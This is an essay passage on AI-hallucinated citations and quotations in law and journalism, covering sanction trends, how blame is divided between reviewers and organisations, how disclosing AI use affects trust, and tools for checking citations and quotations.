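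These cases show that sanctions don't deter everyone, but they don't show how many lawyers started checking because of *Mata*. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) describes the known cases as a tiny share of American litigation and the sanctions so far as relatively moderate. Charlotin, too, told Robert that there were not "that many cases, all things considered".

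The trend is also hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in about the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI tools, which is plausible because the newest models tested by Topaz and colleagues invented fewer references than the older ones.

Several other things affect the count:

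- More lawyers use AI. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.
- More people look for fakes. One court declined to award legal fees to a party partly because its lawyers had not alerted the court to the other side's false citations, as the ABA Journal reports. Lawyers now have a financial reason to look up their opponents' cases.
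- Charlotin finds some cases late. His database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, but if the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of those were new. The latest quarters will probably rise as he adds more.
- The errors are changing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. These are harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist.

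Wider use and closer scrutiny both push the count up, so the earlier rise was poor evidence that sanctions had failed, and neither can explain the recent fall. Delays in adding cases and errors that are harder to spot could explain some of the fall, but there are probably also fewer invented cases to find. The database cannot show whether that is because lawyers fear sanctions or because they have better software.

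Other countries' figures have the same problem. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a British tracker reached 100 cases in October 2026. That count includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, whereas Charlotin mostly requires a court to have found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on hallucinated material.

### The moral crumple zone

If people reliably miss some of a machine's mistakes, it may be unfair to blame whoever was supposed to catch them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made a version of this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and that this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

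The physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues come fairly close to this description. In a real clinic, the hospital would choose the software and decide how many messages each doctor handles, but a wrong answer that harmed a patient would have gone out under the doctor's name. The hospital could say that it had human review, although the experiment suggests that this kind of review misses most errors.

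Peter Vandermeersch is a harder case for Elish's idea. He is a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and ran the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis, which later made him a fellow in "Journalism and Society". In 2026 Menno van den Bos, a freelance journalist, examined Vandermeersch's newsletter and found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts. One post quoted eight people, citing an issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which none of them appeared. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch.

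Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools and then worked from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. He admitted that he had "wrongly put words into people's mouths" and said that some of the quotations were his interpretation of what people had said. He also said he "fell into the trap of hallucinations", which makes the error sound like something that happened to him. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), by one of the people he misquoted, objects that the words could not have been paraphrases because there was nothing to paraphrase, and adds that there is "little accountability in blaming a chatbot".

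The reply that checking was within the writer's power is convincing in Vandermeersch's case. He couldn't control how often the software invented things, but he chose to use it, and he could have searched each report for the sentence before putting it in quotation marks. That takes less than a minute and no technical knowledge. Fifteen posts also suggest a habit rather than a single lapse. He had more reason than most writers to know the risk, because he had decades of experience and part of his job was to explore the responsible use of AI in newsrooms.

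The case for blaming the individual reviewer is less convincing as a general rule. Anyone can check one quotation, but an organisation that asks someone to check hundreds under time pressure can predict that some errors will get through. Whether the blame is fair depends on whether the reviewer had access to the sources, enough time to use them and the authority to reject the draft. A rewrite specialist with a daily quota might have only the access, and calling the failure a personal lapse would then be misleading.

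The organisation can share the blame even when the individual clearly deserves some. The columnist Fintan O'Toole, whom CJR quotes, suspected that Vandermeersch's interest in AI came from his years as an executive looking for ways to cut jobs. That is speculation, but a publisher that wants AI to save staff time should expect some of the time saved to come from less checking.

### What disclosure does to trust

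Disclosure is supposed to help readers decide how much to trust a text. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested its effect on trust in thirteen experiments, reported in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Participants judged people such as professors, analysts and designers, and organisations such as investment funds, some of which disclosed that they had used AI. Participants consistently placed less trust in those that did. This held when the researchers changed the wording of the disclosure and when disclosure was compulsory. Trust was even lower when a third party exposed the AI use.

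Labels can also affect how people judge the text itself. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments with German academic theses in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as AI-generated, even when the labels were wrong.

A writer who discloses AI use is certain to lose some trust, while one who conceals it risks losing more but may never be found out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that disclosure lowers a client's trust in a consultant by 10 points, and being caught concealing AI use lowers it by 25. A selfish consultant would then do better to conceal it if the chance of being caught is below 40%. This incentive to conceal exists whenever readers penalise disclosure and seldom discover concealment.

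Most readers are unlikely to detect undisclosed AI use from the prose. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people distinguished AI-written from human-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy, which is about chance. People who use language models for writing every day do much better. A *Financial Times* column probably has some of them among its readers, but a confidential report may have only three readers. Institutions are therefore most tempted to conceal AI use in documents that the public has little chance to check.

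Detection software may make honest use of AI riskier than disguised use. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on abstracts of research papers. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts that AI had only polished, which many guidelines allow, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts after software had disguised them. An employer who punished every flagged text would therefore mostly punish people who had followed the rules.

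The evidence that labels help readers avoid false statements is weak, so they may not justify these drawbacks. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to wrong answers from AI. In a randomised trial with medical students, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how far they followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of a particular false claim.

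A general label gives readers reason to doubt everything in the text equally, but it doesn't help them find the errors. More specific help worked better in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, and they caught more errors when researchers told them where the system tended to fail. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. New York City could have warned visitors that its chatbot often got questions about tips and tenants wrong, but once it knew this, stopping the bot from answering them would have made more sense.

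Disclosure to an editor or client has a clearer purpose than disclosure to readers. A newspaper's readers can do little with the knowledge that a columnist used AI, but the opinion editor can ask for the earlier draft, check the quotations or reject the piece. If Deloitte had mentioned the second use of AI, the department that hired it could have looked up the citations before publication. The trust penalty still applies, so a writer may fear that disclosure will lose them the commission. An editor who wants honest answers has to treat disclosed use more leniently than concealed use, and say so in advance.

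Courts already reward candour about AI use, but only once someone has found the error. Belanger (2025), in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, examined 23 cases in which judges had sanctioned lawyers over AI hallucinations. In many, the judges said that admitting the AI use was the simplest way to avoid or reduce the sanction. Lawyers who lie about it at least risk a harsher one.

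### Citation checkers, logs, limits and signatures

Software can do part of the checking. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free service that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. A similar service would probably have flagged all the invented cases in the *Mata* brief. Hicks, who works for the project, stresses that the service shows only that a case exists, not that it supports the lawyer's point. *GhostCite* (2026), which describes a similar tool for research papers, notes that title matching can miss a fake citation that closely resembles a real paper and wrongly flag a real paper that is poorly indexed.

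| Error | Does a citation lookup find it? | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Usually | Confirm that it isn't just missing from the index |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | No | Read the relevant part |
| Invented quotation from a real source | Not unless the tool searches the full text | Search the source for the words |
| Important source left out | No | Repeat some of the research |

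AI reviewers can look for a wider range of errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Using several different systems therefore seems worthwhile when a mistake would have serious consequences, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, and people would soon ignore a tool that raised too many. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) did reasonably well at avoiding false alarms, as human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged. It caught 60% of planted errors.

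Logs of AI use make it much easier to find out what went wrong and can help an editor decide what to check first, though they don't prevent errors by themselves. The habits that Liu and colleagues observed, such as pasting whole paragraphs without changes, are visible in keyboard and mouse records. But recording every keystroke would be intrusive, and these patterns are too rough to justify accusing anyone. A note of which tool the writer used, and for which passages, would give an editor most of the benefit.

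Limits on which tasks people may use AI for work best where a safe alternative takes almost no extra effort. Ars Technica's ban on using AI to extract quotations is a good example, because copying and pasting is just as quick. A ban on using AI for any research would create more work, and people would have more reason to break it secretly.

Named sign-off makes one person confirm that the checks took place. In 2026, one American state changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That wording is better than a general promise to take responsibility because it specifies what the signer must check. But the lawyers in *Mata* also signed their filings, so a signature is weak evidence that anyone opened the sources.

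Sign-off could be strengthened by requiring something that is difficult to produce without checking. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to make lawyers attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. A careless lawyer could still attach a fake copy, as happened in *Mata*, so the copy should come from a court or a recognised database. A newsroom could similarly require a link to the source of each quotation. The person signing would then have most of the material needed to check the work, and a second person could check a sample in a few minutes.
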